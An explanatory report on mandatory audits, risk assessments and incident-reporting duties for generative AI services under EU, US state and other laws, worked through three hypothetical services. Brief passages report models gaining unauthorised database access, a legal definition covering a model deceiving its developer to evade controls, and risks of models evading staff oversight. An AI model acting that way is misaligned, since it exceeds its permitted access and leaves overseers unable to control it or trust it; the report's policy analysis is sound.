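# Mandatory audits and incident-response duties for generative AI platforms

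## What the duties are and why they were introduced

Generative AI services, such as image generators and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, produce text, images, audio or video on request. Since 2025, legislators in the European Union, several US states and elsewhere have begun to place five duties on the companies behind these services. The companies must assess a service before launch, submit to independent audits, report serious failures to an authority, remove harmful output, and fix whatever allowed it. They face penalties if they don't comply. Some duties fall on the developer, which trains the AI model, and others on the operator, which offers the service to the public, whether or not it also trained the model.

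Three different worries produced these laws. The oldest concerns frontier models, which the US state laws define as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Someone might use one for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or its developer might lose control of it. California responded in 2025 with SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to check. They note that in the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

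The second worry arose from the deaths of teenagers after long chatbot conversations, among them Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited self-harm and suicides among chatbot users in its analysis of SB 1119, a bill to protect children who use chatbots. The bill became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters (2026). The third worry arose in the winter of 2025-26, when users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, had it digitally undress women in photographs and in several cases produce sexualised images of children (NYU Stern, *The Grok Nudify Controversy*, 2026). *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (Brussels Signal, 2026) linked the outrage over those images to a new EU ban on AI systems that make them. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

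Safety laws often follow harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the US required drug makers to get approval before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. The frontier laws are a partial exception, since legislators acted mostly on forecasts. But when Brundage and colleagues compared the California and New York frontier laws with a list of AI risks, they found that neither covers the category that includes emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm.

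### Model, product and platform

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. It rents access to a developer's model, writes standing instructions for it, adds a filter that blocks certain answers, and asks customers to log in. A customer then receives a dangerous answer about doses and posts it on a social network, where ten thousand people read it.

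This involved three layers. The model is the trained system that generates answers to questions, and thousands of other businesses may rent the same one. The product is everything the pharmacy chain built around the model. The platform is the network where the answer spread. One group of companies can control all three, as happened with Grok, but often each has a different owner.

Who owes a duty depends largely on the layer, because the layer determines who can act on the problem. The developer can retrain the model but has never seen the pharmacy's instructions, which the pharmacy can rewrite within the hour. The pharmacy cannot change the model, and the social network can only delete the post. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that suppressing prohibited content works more reliably in the model than in each product separately, but that a developer cannot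 foresee every risk that appears once somebody else has built a product on its model. Neither layer can therefore carry the whole burden. They call this a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge lie with different companies and none of them sees the full risk. The problem is worse for the paper's subject, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, but it also applies to the pharmacy's chatbot.

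The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, deals with this by assigning roles. It separates providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, meaning people or bodies that use a system under their own authority. "Provider" covers both the developer and whoever markets the finished product, so the pharmacy chain is a provider even though it trained nothing. Under a 2026 amendment, a company that repurposes someone else's system for a use the Act classes as high-risk becomes its provider, and the original provider must help with documentation and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

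California and New York's frontier laws instead base the heavier duties on characteristics of the developer, chiefly its size. This avoids arguments about what a system is for, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that a small company with a very capable product may escape those duties.

Platforms mostly fall under separate laws. After the Grok images appeared, the UK media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and the European Commission signalled that it would review X's compliance with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A company that both generates and hosts an image can therefore face two sets of rules for it.

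### The five duties

- Assessment before launch: the company writes a risk assessment, its own documented study of what harm the service could do, and in most versions of the duty also tests the service.
- Independent audit: an outside party, free of financial ties to the company, examines whether the company complies with a law or with its own published safety rules.
- Incident reporting: the company tells an authority about certain failures within a reporting deadline, which starts when the company learns of the event.
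- Removal and repair: the company takes down a particular item within a removal deadline, and under a repair duty it also changes the service so that the failure does not recur.
- Penalties: an authority, or in some places an injured person, can act against a company that fails in any of the above.

The third and the last of these vary most from law to law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of a reportable incident. The EU's "serious incident" depends mainly on harm that has already happened, such as a death or the lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. California's "critical safety incident" also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Because such deception counts even if it harms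 nobody, a developer could have to report the same near miss in California but not in the EU.

Besides imposing fines, authorities under the AI Act can order a company to withdraw a system from the market or restrict access to it. The Act does not give individuals a right to sue, though other European law may. The version of SB 1119 that the California committee analysed gave that right to children harmed by a violation.

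### Risk assessment, evaluation and audit

These three terms mean different things, although people often use them interchangeably. Before launch, the pharmacy chain's staff write a risk assessment. In it, they record that a customer in distress might ask what dose of a painkiller is fatal, estimate how likely and how serious this is, and name the filter that should catch the question.

They then send the chatbot 2,000 questions of this sort and find that it gives the dose in 14 of its replies. This is an evaluation, a term Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or characterises the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. The finding of 14 in 2,000 does not establish whether that rate is tolerable, or whether the company tested the version that it later put on its website.

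An auditor examines those matters. She reads the test logs, checks that the tested version and the launched version match, asks what the staff did about the 14 replies, and may run a new evaluation herself. She then compares her findings with a standard, without which she could offer only an opinion. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance.

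Outside auditors are needed because a company eager to launch a product is poorly placed to decide that it is unsafe. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Internal audits help companies improve, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders put little trust in them, partly because companies rarely share the results. The law now requires outside audits, but the profession meant to carry them out is not yet established. Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that most outside evaluators of frontier AI had no more access than an ordinary user, and that audits of the depth they propose did not yet exist.

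### Three kinds of consent

A fifteen-year-old can open an account with an image generator with his mother's approval, tick a box about the use of his data, and upload a photograph of his teacher without the teacher's agreement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act on realistic intimate imagery of an identifiable person without that person's own consent. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). If a company designs a system to make such imagery, its safeguards must include a way to collect and demonstrate this consent. This is awkward in practice because the person depicted may never have heard of the service.

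The box about data falls under privacy law. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, allows a company to process personal data on several grounds, including the user's consent and "legitimate interests", meaning the company's own reasons weighed against the user's rights. *The EU Digital Omnibuses*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes a proposal that would presume the second ground applies to developing and operating AI systems, and would give people stronger rights to opt out. Safety duties also encourage companies to keep more data. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would use short notes about earlier warning signs in a user's conversations, kept for a limited time, to recognise danger that no single conversation reveals. Sidhu and colleagues list the privacy of such records among the difficulties of monitoring for incidents.

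The mother's approval is parental consent, which covers only a child's use of a service or of some of its features. No parent can authorise sexual images of a child. The EU ban on AI systems that generate such images has no exception for consent. It has only a narrow exception where national law recognises a defence, for example for criminal investigators or for people testing whether a system complies.

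### Four older traditions

Legislators drew on product safety law, financial audit, data-breach notification, and the internet's notice-and-takedown rules when they designed the five duties. Each tradition rests on assumptions about what it governs, and several of those assumptions do not hold for generative models.

The influence of product safety law is clearest in Europe. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as a module of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system for regulating products. Under that system, a manufacturer must show that a product meets the requirements before selling it, and authorities can pull a dangerous product from the market. The framework assumes that a product has a specific purpose, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains, so legislators had to add provisions for general-purpose models, which might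 otherwise have fallen outside it.

Product safety also relies on defects that an engineer can reproduce. A kettle that overheats in a kitchen will overheat in a laboratory. By contrast, OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade in long ones. The chatbot might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A tester who puts each question in a fresh conversation will never see this failure. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in its internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the failure rate before or after, so the figure does not show how much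 of the problem remains, and OpenAI still called detecting slowly emerging risk a long-term challenge.

When a generative AI system fails, there is also no single part to replace. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a fatal dose, the cause may lie in the developer's training, the pharmacy's instructions or the filter, and quite possibly in how they interact. The recitals of the EU ban, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, reflect this by listing possible safeguards that range from cleaning the training data to restricting what users may do. The ban nevertheless keeps the engineer's idea of a defect. Where a company never intended its system to make the forbidden images, the ban applies only if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing. This limit is understandable, because no company could promise that a model will never produce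 a freak result. But applying it requires deciding how often an output must recur to count as reproducible, a question that seldom arises with ordinary products such as kettles.

Financial audits showed that outsiders can examine a company's confidential information under professional rules and publish a conclusion that others rely on. They work because accountants share settled standards and last year's accounts don't change. AI auditors have neither advantage. Verma and colleagues find no established tools, metrics or processes comparable to those in finance, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the company keeps changing the model and the software around it. Auditors also failed at Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues use both cases as warnings about independence,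 to show what can happen when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large clients.

Deadlines that start when a company learns of an event follow the model of data-breach notification. The GDPR contains such a duty for leaks of personal data, and the law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *The Digital Omnibus*, reports a draft plan to cut paperwork by limiting this duty to critical incidents. A breach is fairly easy to define because data has left the company that held it, and that company is usually best placed to find out. AI failures are harder to define, and the signs may be scattered among a developer, a cloud host and several operators. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also ask whether the same failure in many conversations is one incident or many, and there is no agreed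 answer.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a different precedent from transport, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects confidential reports for the US aviation regulator. The system is meant to pool experience and warn others, and confidentiality encourages people to come forward. A regime that treats each report mainly as evidence for a fine will probably receive fewer reports.

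Under notice and takedown, a person complains about an item and the platform removes it. US copyright law made this approach familiar in the late 1990s. It suits cases where somebody else posted the item and removal ends the matter. A generator makes the item itself and can make another seconds later, and the user may never post it anywhere. NYU Stern concluded from the Grok episode that reactive moderation is no longer enough. Accordingly, under the EU's recitals, complaint handling is one safeguard among many, and providers are expected to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. How much they can correct again depends on the layer. An operator that runs its generator through a website can change it for every user at once, but a developer that has released a model for download cannot change the copies. The recitals call only for corrective measures that are reasonable given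 how the company released the system.

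## Working out which laws apply to a service

Before a company can plan for any of the five duties, it has to know which laws cover it. That depends on how much computation went into the model, how much the company earns, what the service does, whether children may use it, and where its users are. Three invented services differ on most of these points, though each accepts users in the United States, the EU and the UK.

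- Service A is a general chatbot. Its owner trained the model itself, using 3 x 10^26 operations, and earns $5 billion a year. The chatbot has 60 million monthly users in the EU.
- Service B is a companion chatbot that admits teenagers. Its owner earns $30 million a year and buys access to another company's model.
- Service C is an image generator inside a social network. The network has 50 million monthly users in the EU, and its owner has an annual turnover of €3 billion.

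In the table, "in force" means that companies must already comply, and "enacted" means that the law has passed but its duties start later.

| Type | Law | Who it covers | Status and start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the heavier duties need revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds, for models with some connection to New York | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 |
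| | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |
| | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any company placing such a model on the EU market; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Child safety | California SB 243 | Anyone offering a companion chatbot platform to users in California | In force since 1 January 2026; annual reports start 1 July 2027 |
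| | California SB 1119 | Anyone offering a companion chatbot to users in California; most duties apply only if children may use it | Enacted; main duties start 1 July 2027, first audits due by 1 January 2029 |
| | Brazil's digital statute for children and adolescents | Digital services aimed at children in Brazil or likely to attract them | In force since March 2026 |
| | Australia's online safety codes on age-restricted material | Online services available in Australia, including companion chatbots | In force for chatbots since March 2026 |
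| Intimate imagery | EU ban in Regulation 2026/1744 | Companies of any size that supply or use AI systems to make the prohibited material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| | US Take It Down Act | Anyone who publishes the images; the removal duty covers sites and apps that mainly host users' content | Offences in force since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
| | UK measures | Anyone who creates, or asks for, an intimate image of an adult without consent | In force since February 2026; the government announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025 |
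| Platforms | EU Digital Services Act | Online intermediaries with EU users; the heaviest duties apply to designated services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | In force in full since February 2024 |
| | UK Online Safety Act | Services on which users share content, and search services | Main duties in force since 2025; the government announced an extension to all chatbots in February 2026 |
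| | India's IT Rules | Online intermediaries, including those that help users make synthetic media | Synthetic-media rules in force since February 2026 |
| General AI rules | China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | In force since August 2023 |
| | China's human-like interaction measures | Services in mainland China that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally | In force since July 2026 |
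| | South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses that affect the Korean market or users there | In force since January 2026 |
| | Vietnam's AI law | Organisations with AI activities in Vietnam, including foreign ones | In force since March 2026 |

### Start dates in Illinois, California and the EU

Law firms give different dates for the Illinois law's requirements. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 for everything except the audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), puts the duty to publish a safety framework in 2028, along with the audit.

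The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports Levi and colleagues. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty applies only "Beginning January 1, 2028". The audit duty starts on that day too, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027. The Act sets no separate date for reporting incidents or for publishing a short transparency report with each new model, so those duties also start on 1 January 2027.

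A large developer must summarise in its transparency report the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not require it to have a framework throughout 2027. This gap probably matters little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have one.

A gap between California's two chatbot laws may matter more. The governor approved SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The law gives operators some duties to every user, such as keeping a protocol for conversations about suicide. Other duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors, such as telling them that they are talking to an AI. SB 1119 replaces the duties to known minors with a much longer list.

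The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), postpones most of that list to 1 July 2027, but not the deletion. California statutes ordinarily take effect on the first of January after the governor signs them. If that rule applies here, the old duties to known minors will lapse six months before most of the new ones begin. The requirement to establish users' ages is not postponed either, so it appears to start in January.

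The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which introduced the ban on intimate imagery, gave companies whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking the output as artificial. The ban took effect on the same day. The marking rule covers synthetic text, images, audio and video, so it applies to all three services. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They would affect Service B only if it moved into a listed field, such as education or recruitment.

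### Service A, the large developer

Service A falls under all four frontier-model laws. Its model took three times the computation that defines a frontier model in the US state laws, and thirty times the EU threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU presumes a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the EU presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but cannot use that argument against the state definitions.

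One calculation should work for all three states, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely track those of SB 53 and the amended New York act. Under the Illinois definition, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 9 x 10^25 operations in the original run, just below the threshold, and then another 2 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 x 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

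Revenue then determines how much the developer must do. In Illinois, a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Service A's owner earns ten times that. A start-up below the threshold that trained an equally powerful model would still have to report incidents and publish the short transparency report, but would not need a framework or an audit.

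These laws also cover a narrow range of harms. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. If Service A encouraged one teenager to harm himself, the frontier laws would hardly apply.

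California's chatbot laws might apply to Service A. They define a companion chatbot by what it can do, so its owner's description of the product doesn't settle whether they apply. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines it as a system with "adaptive, human-like responses" that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. A general chatbot that remembers its users and chats warmly could meet this definition, even if most people use it to write emails. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's companion-chatbot law, passed earlier in 2025, also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted. California's definition omits those features, which makes it slightly broader. California excludes bots used only for customer service,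 but Service A does far more than that. Its owner would be wise to assume that SB 243 and SB 1119 apply.

The location of a company's headquarters makes little difference. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act covers anyone who places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies outside the EU. In the United States, DLA Piper notes that New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while California and Illinois set no minimum level of activity. However, Illinois prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement.

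The 60 million EU users exceed the 45 million threshold for the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties, but those duties apply only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated. It is not obvious that a chatbot answering one person at a time hosts or spreads anything, though one that searches the web and summarises the results looks much more like a search engine. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows for an AI system to be a platform or search engine in its own right, because it refers to systems that "constitute" a very large platform or search engine as well as to those built into one.

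The same amendment determines who supervises Service A under the AI Act. When one company develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office has sole authority to supervise the system, except in some areas, such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will use its powers.

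### Service B, the small companion chatbot

Service B trains no model, so the frontier laws apply to its supplier, not to it. This would be less certain if Service B fine-tuned the model it buys. The Illinois definition counts the computing power used for fine-tuning together with that used for the original training, so a modified frontier model remains above the threshold however little the modification took. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who trains such a model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which suggests that the company must have used that much itself. A start-up that briefly fine-tunes a rented model has not. The second reading seems more natural, but courts do not have to adopt it.

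In the EU, Service B is a provider of an AI system, like the pharmacy chain with its rented model. Because a different company developed the model, a national authority supervises the service, not the AI Office. The ban on intimate imagery has no exemption for small companies. It covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material, so a companion that only writes is unlikely to breach the rule on adults. Adding a voice could change this, because the recitals mention a person's voice alongside the face and body. Sexual audio in the recognisable voice of a real actress could fall within the ban.

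Service B faces most of its obligations in California. SB 243 has no size threshold. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 1119, SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. SB 1119 uses nearly the same definition. Its exceptions, for colleges that offer a chatbot only in educational settings and for employers that offer one only to staff, don't cover Service B.

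A company can reduce how much of SB 1119 applies to it by excluding teenagers. If it continues to admit them, it owes the full set of child-safety duties from July 2027, including a risk assessment. If it excludes them, most of the law no longer applies, leaving the rules on establishing users' ages and publishing a description of how it does so. The company can also decline to determine ages if it gives every user the protections meant for children. Some small companies will probably conclude that excluding teenagers is cheapest. The law would then either protect those teenagers by removing their access to the product or push them towards services that check ages badly.

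Service B may not need the independent child-safety audit for several years. Until 2032, California exempts operators whose gross revenue in the previous calendar year was below $500 million. The exemption spares small companies a considerable expense, but revenue is a poor guide to risk. A companion built to form attachments with teenagers may do more harm per user than a general chatbot a hundred times its size. The Illinois Act also counts the revenue of affiliates, whereas the California exemption refers only to the operator's own revenue, so a large group might keep a chatbot subsidiary below the threshold.

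A law written for platforms can miss some chatbots, as the UK's Online Safety Act shows. Ofcom explained in January 2026 that the Act did not cover a chatbot that talks only with its own user, does not search several websites and cannot produce pornography. A text-only companion chatbot could meet all three conditions. A month later, the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to every chatbot.

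### Service C, the image generator in a social network

Service C only makes pictures, so it is not a companion chatbot. It also falls outside the three state frontier laws unless its model took more than 10^26 operations. Even then, its owner could argue that the model lacks the "generality of output" that the Illinois definition requires. The €3 billion turnover doesn't change this, because revenue matters under the state laws only once the model qualifies. The EU's rules for general-purpose models could apply well below 10^26 operations, but only if the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

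The intimate-imagery and platform laws apply in full. The EU ban covers the generator. The Take It Down Act covers the network because it mainly hosts what users post. The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act also cover the network. With 50 million monthly EU users, the network is above the 45 million threshold for designation as a very large online platform. The threshold applies to the network's users, so it would not help the company to show that only two million of them ever open the generator.

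Designation also changes who enforces the AI Act. The AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems that form part of a designated platform, even if another company made the model. Until the Commission designates the network, a national authority supervises the generator, unless the owner developed both the model and the generator. If an outside company provides the generator and the network only uses it, the AI Office supervises the provider, but its exclusive competence does not extend to the network as deployer. A scandal over the generator's images could then involve the AI Office, a national authority, and the Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act.

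### Expanding to other countries

A company that expands beyond the United States and the EU will find that other jurisdictions address the same subjects but have much less binding law on them. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Their sample includes the UK, India, South Korea, Australia and Brazil, as well as the EU, but excludes China, the United States and Vietnam.

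Five researchers read the official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, looking for rules in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the monitoring that supports them, and serious incident reporting. They recorded a rule as absent only after completing a predefined search and consulting an outside expert about the result. The gaps they report are therefore more credible than those in most AI policy trackers, where a gap can mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody checked.

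The researchers found that sixteen jurisdictions had rules in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions had rules in all four areas, and only five had more than one provision in each. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. The 22% figure should be read with care because the researchers generally counted each section of a document as one provision, so a long guidance document can outweigh a short statute. The finding about evaluation duties does not depend on how they counted.

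Service A would therefore gain few new duties as a developer by entering these markets. Services B and C would gain more, because most of the binding duties fall on those who deploy systems, run platforms or already answer to a regulator. Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions concern how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A regulator that can only restrict use generally has to wait for misuse before it can act.

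Schwab and colleagues give arguments for and against the idea that one strict jurisdiction could set the standard for the rest. Companies rebuilt their data systems around the GDPR and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. AI rules are easier to divide, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. However, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and maintaining a separate model for each market is expensive. Developers are therefore likely to apply strict safety training in every market but provide the full documentation only in Europe.

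### Federal threats to the state laws

Congress could cancel or narrow the state laws before some of their duties begin. Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. It considered doing so for AI in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

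President Trump then tried a different route, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also used federal broadband funding as leverage over states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make one expensive to defend and may discourage other states from passing their own. The order did not stop Illinois, which acted in July 2026 despite what Levi and colleagues call the administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers.

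Only Congress could remove the state laws outright, and the proposed FRONTIER Act is among the bills that raise this possibility. DLA Piper describes another proposal, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by two legislators. It would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers.

Federal law is not equally likely to override the two kinds of state law. The 2025 order directed officials to propose a national framework to Congress, but not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. Service B's owner would therefore be unwise to delay preparing for SB 1119 in the hope that federal law will override it. Service A's owner has more reason to follow events in Congress.

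### One national rule or many state rules

The case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly make a different one for Illinois, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for residents of the other forty-nine, who had no vote on them. The dangers are national too, since the harm from a biological weapon would not be confined to one state. Separate laws also create more work for developers. Levi and colleagues note that a developer has 72 hours to report an incident in New York and Illinois but 15 days in California, and they call the result a patchwork.

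That word overstates the problem for now. DLA Piper finds the three frontier laws very similar, except for the Illinois audit, and sees an emerging "de facto national standard". A company that meets the shorter deadline also meets the longer one. The complaint would be stronger if one state required what another prohibited, but neither law firm gives an example of that.

Supporters of state action reply that the alternative is often no rule at all. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. States can also test rules on a smaller scale. Illinois added mandatory audits to a framework taken largely from California, and Virginia has told its officials to study whether licensed private verifiers would work. If the audits prove useless, Congress can learn that from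 one state's experience.

The effect of displacing state laws depends on what replaces them. A federal statute with comparable duties would reduce some duplication with little loss of safety. A moratorium without federal duties would leave only developers' voluntary commitments. People who argue for "one national standard" may mean either, so it is worth checking which a bill contains.

Illinois accepts part of the argument for uniformity that developers make against a state frontier law. Its Act gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so Chicago and other cities that could otherwise have passed their own frontier laws cannot do so.

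### How a federal standard could substitute in Illinois

The Illinois Act also provides for a federal standard that does not pre-empt state law. The state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, is to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that a developer may follow in place of the Act. To qualify, a federal document must meet these conditions:

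- Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to those of Illinois, or stricter. It need not require reports to Illinois itself.
- It aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways.
- It requires independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, again on equivalent or stricter terms.

Suppose Congress passed a law that met all of these conditions, and the agency designated it. Service A's owner would declare to the agency that it intended to comply with the Illinois Act by following the federal law. Illinois would then treat the company as compliant to the extent that it met the federal requirements. The company could later withdraw its declaration, but if it broke the federal rules before then, it would violate the Illinois Act. The state attorney general could sue even if federal officials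 had decided not to act.

Under this arrangement, Illinois judges whether the federal standard is good enough and keeps its power to enforce, whereas pre-emption would take that decision away from the state. If the federal standard later falls short, the agency must update its guidance. The audit condition will probably be the hardest to meet. The Great American AI Act draft might come close, since it includes audits by licensed organisations, but a law limited to disclosure and incident reports would not qualify.

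### Challenges in court

Companies can also challenge the state laws under the US Constitution, whatever Congress does. Their best argument is probably based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the part of a California law that required online businesses to assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The judges thought this requirement probably forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject.

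SB 1119 also requires an assessment of harm to children, including severe psychological or emotional harm, so it could plausibly face a similar challenge. California could answer that much of the material in the earlier case came from other people, whereas a chatbot operator studies how its own product behaves, much as a carmaker tests its brakes. The frontier laws are somewhat easier to defend on this point because they require a developer to describe its safety practices but mostly let it choose them.

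SB 1119 also affects what a chatbot may tell a child. For example, an operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be conscious or flattering a child excessively. This restricts speech in the constitutional sense only if a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that it does, early in a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used the companion service Character.AI. One trial court ruling does not settle the question, and much of the law on chatbots depends on the answer.

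A challenge based on interstate commerce looks weaker. Developers could argue that California in effect regulates training done in Texas. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork came from other states. Like the pork law, the frontier laws treat local and out-of-state companies the same.

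A successful challenge may invalidate only part of a statute. Both SB 1119 and the Illinois Act provide that if a court strikes down one provision, the others stay in force wherever they can work without it. Service B could win a case against the limits on flattery and still have to carry out its risk assessment.

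## Assessing and testing a service before launch

If Service A's owner plans to release a new model in March 2027, US state laws require it to have published a safety framework and a report on the model by then. EU law also requires it to have assessed and reduced the model's risks. Under SB 1119, Service B will have to assess its risks to children. Service C needs adequate safeguards against intimate imagery before it can offer its generator in the EU.

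### The safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's standing plan for managing catastrophic risk from its frontier models. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it.

The framework has to cover ten subjects. The central one is thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Service A's owner might set one at the point where the model gives a biology student substantial help in growing a dangerous virus. The framework then describes which safeguards the developer will add once a model reaches that point, and how the developer will review those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company.

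The developer must also cover the use of outside evaluators and the protection of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer must also cover risks from its internal use of a model, such as the model evading staff oversight.

California specifies the subjects a developer must address but leaves the content to the developer. It sets no threshold of its own and requires no particular test. Even for outside evaluators, the developer only has to describe how it uses them, so a developer that rarely does could probably comply by saying so.

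The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same list, but its wording is slightly more demanding because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. More importantly, New York's Department of Financial Services can issue further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the agency overseeing California's law has no such broad power. Illinois will require a framework on the same ten subjects from 2028.

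### The report due at release

All three states require a transparency report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. Every frontier developer must list basic facts, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Many developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and limitations, and a card that contains these items meets the requirement. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check the claims more easily.

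A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

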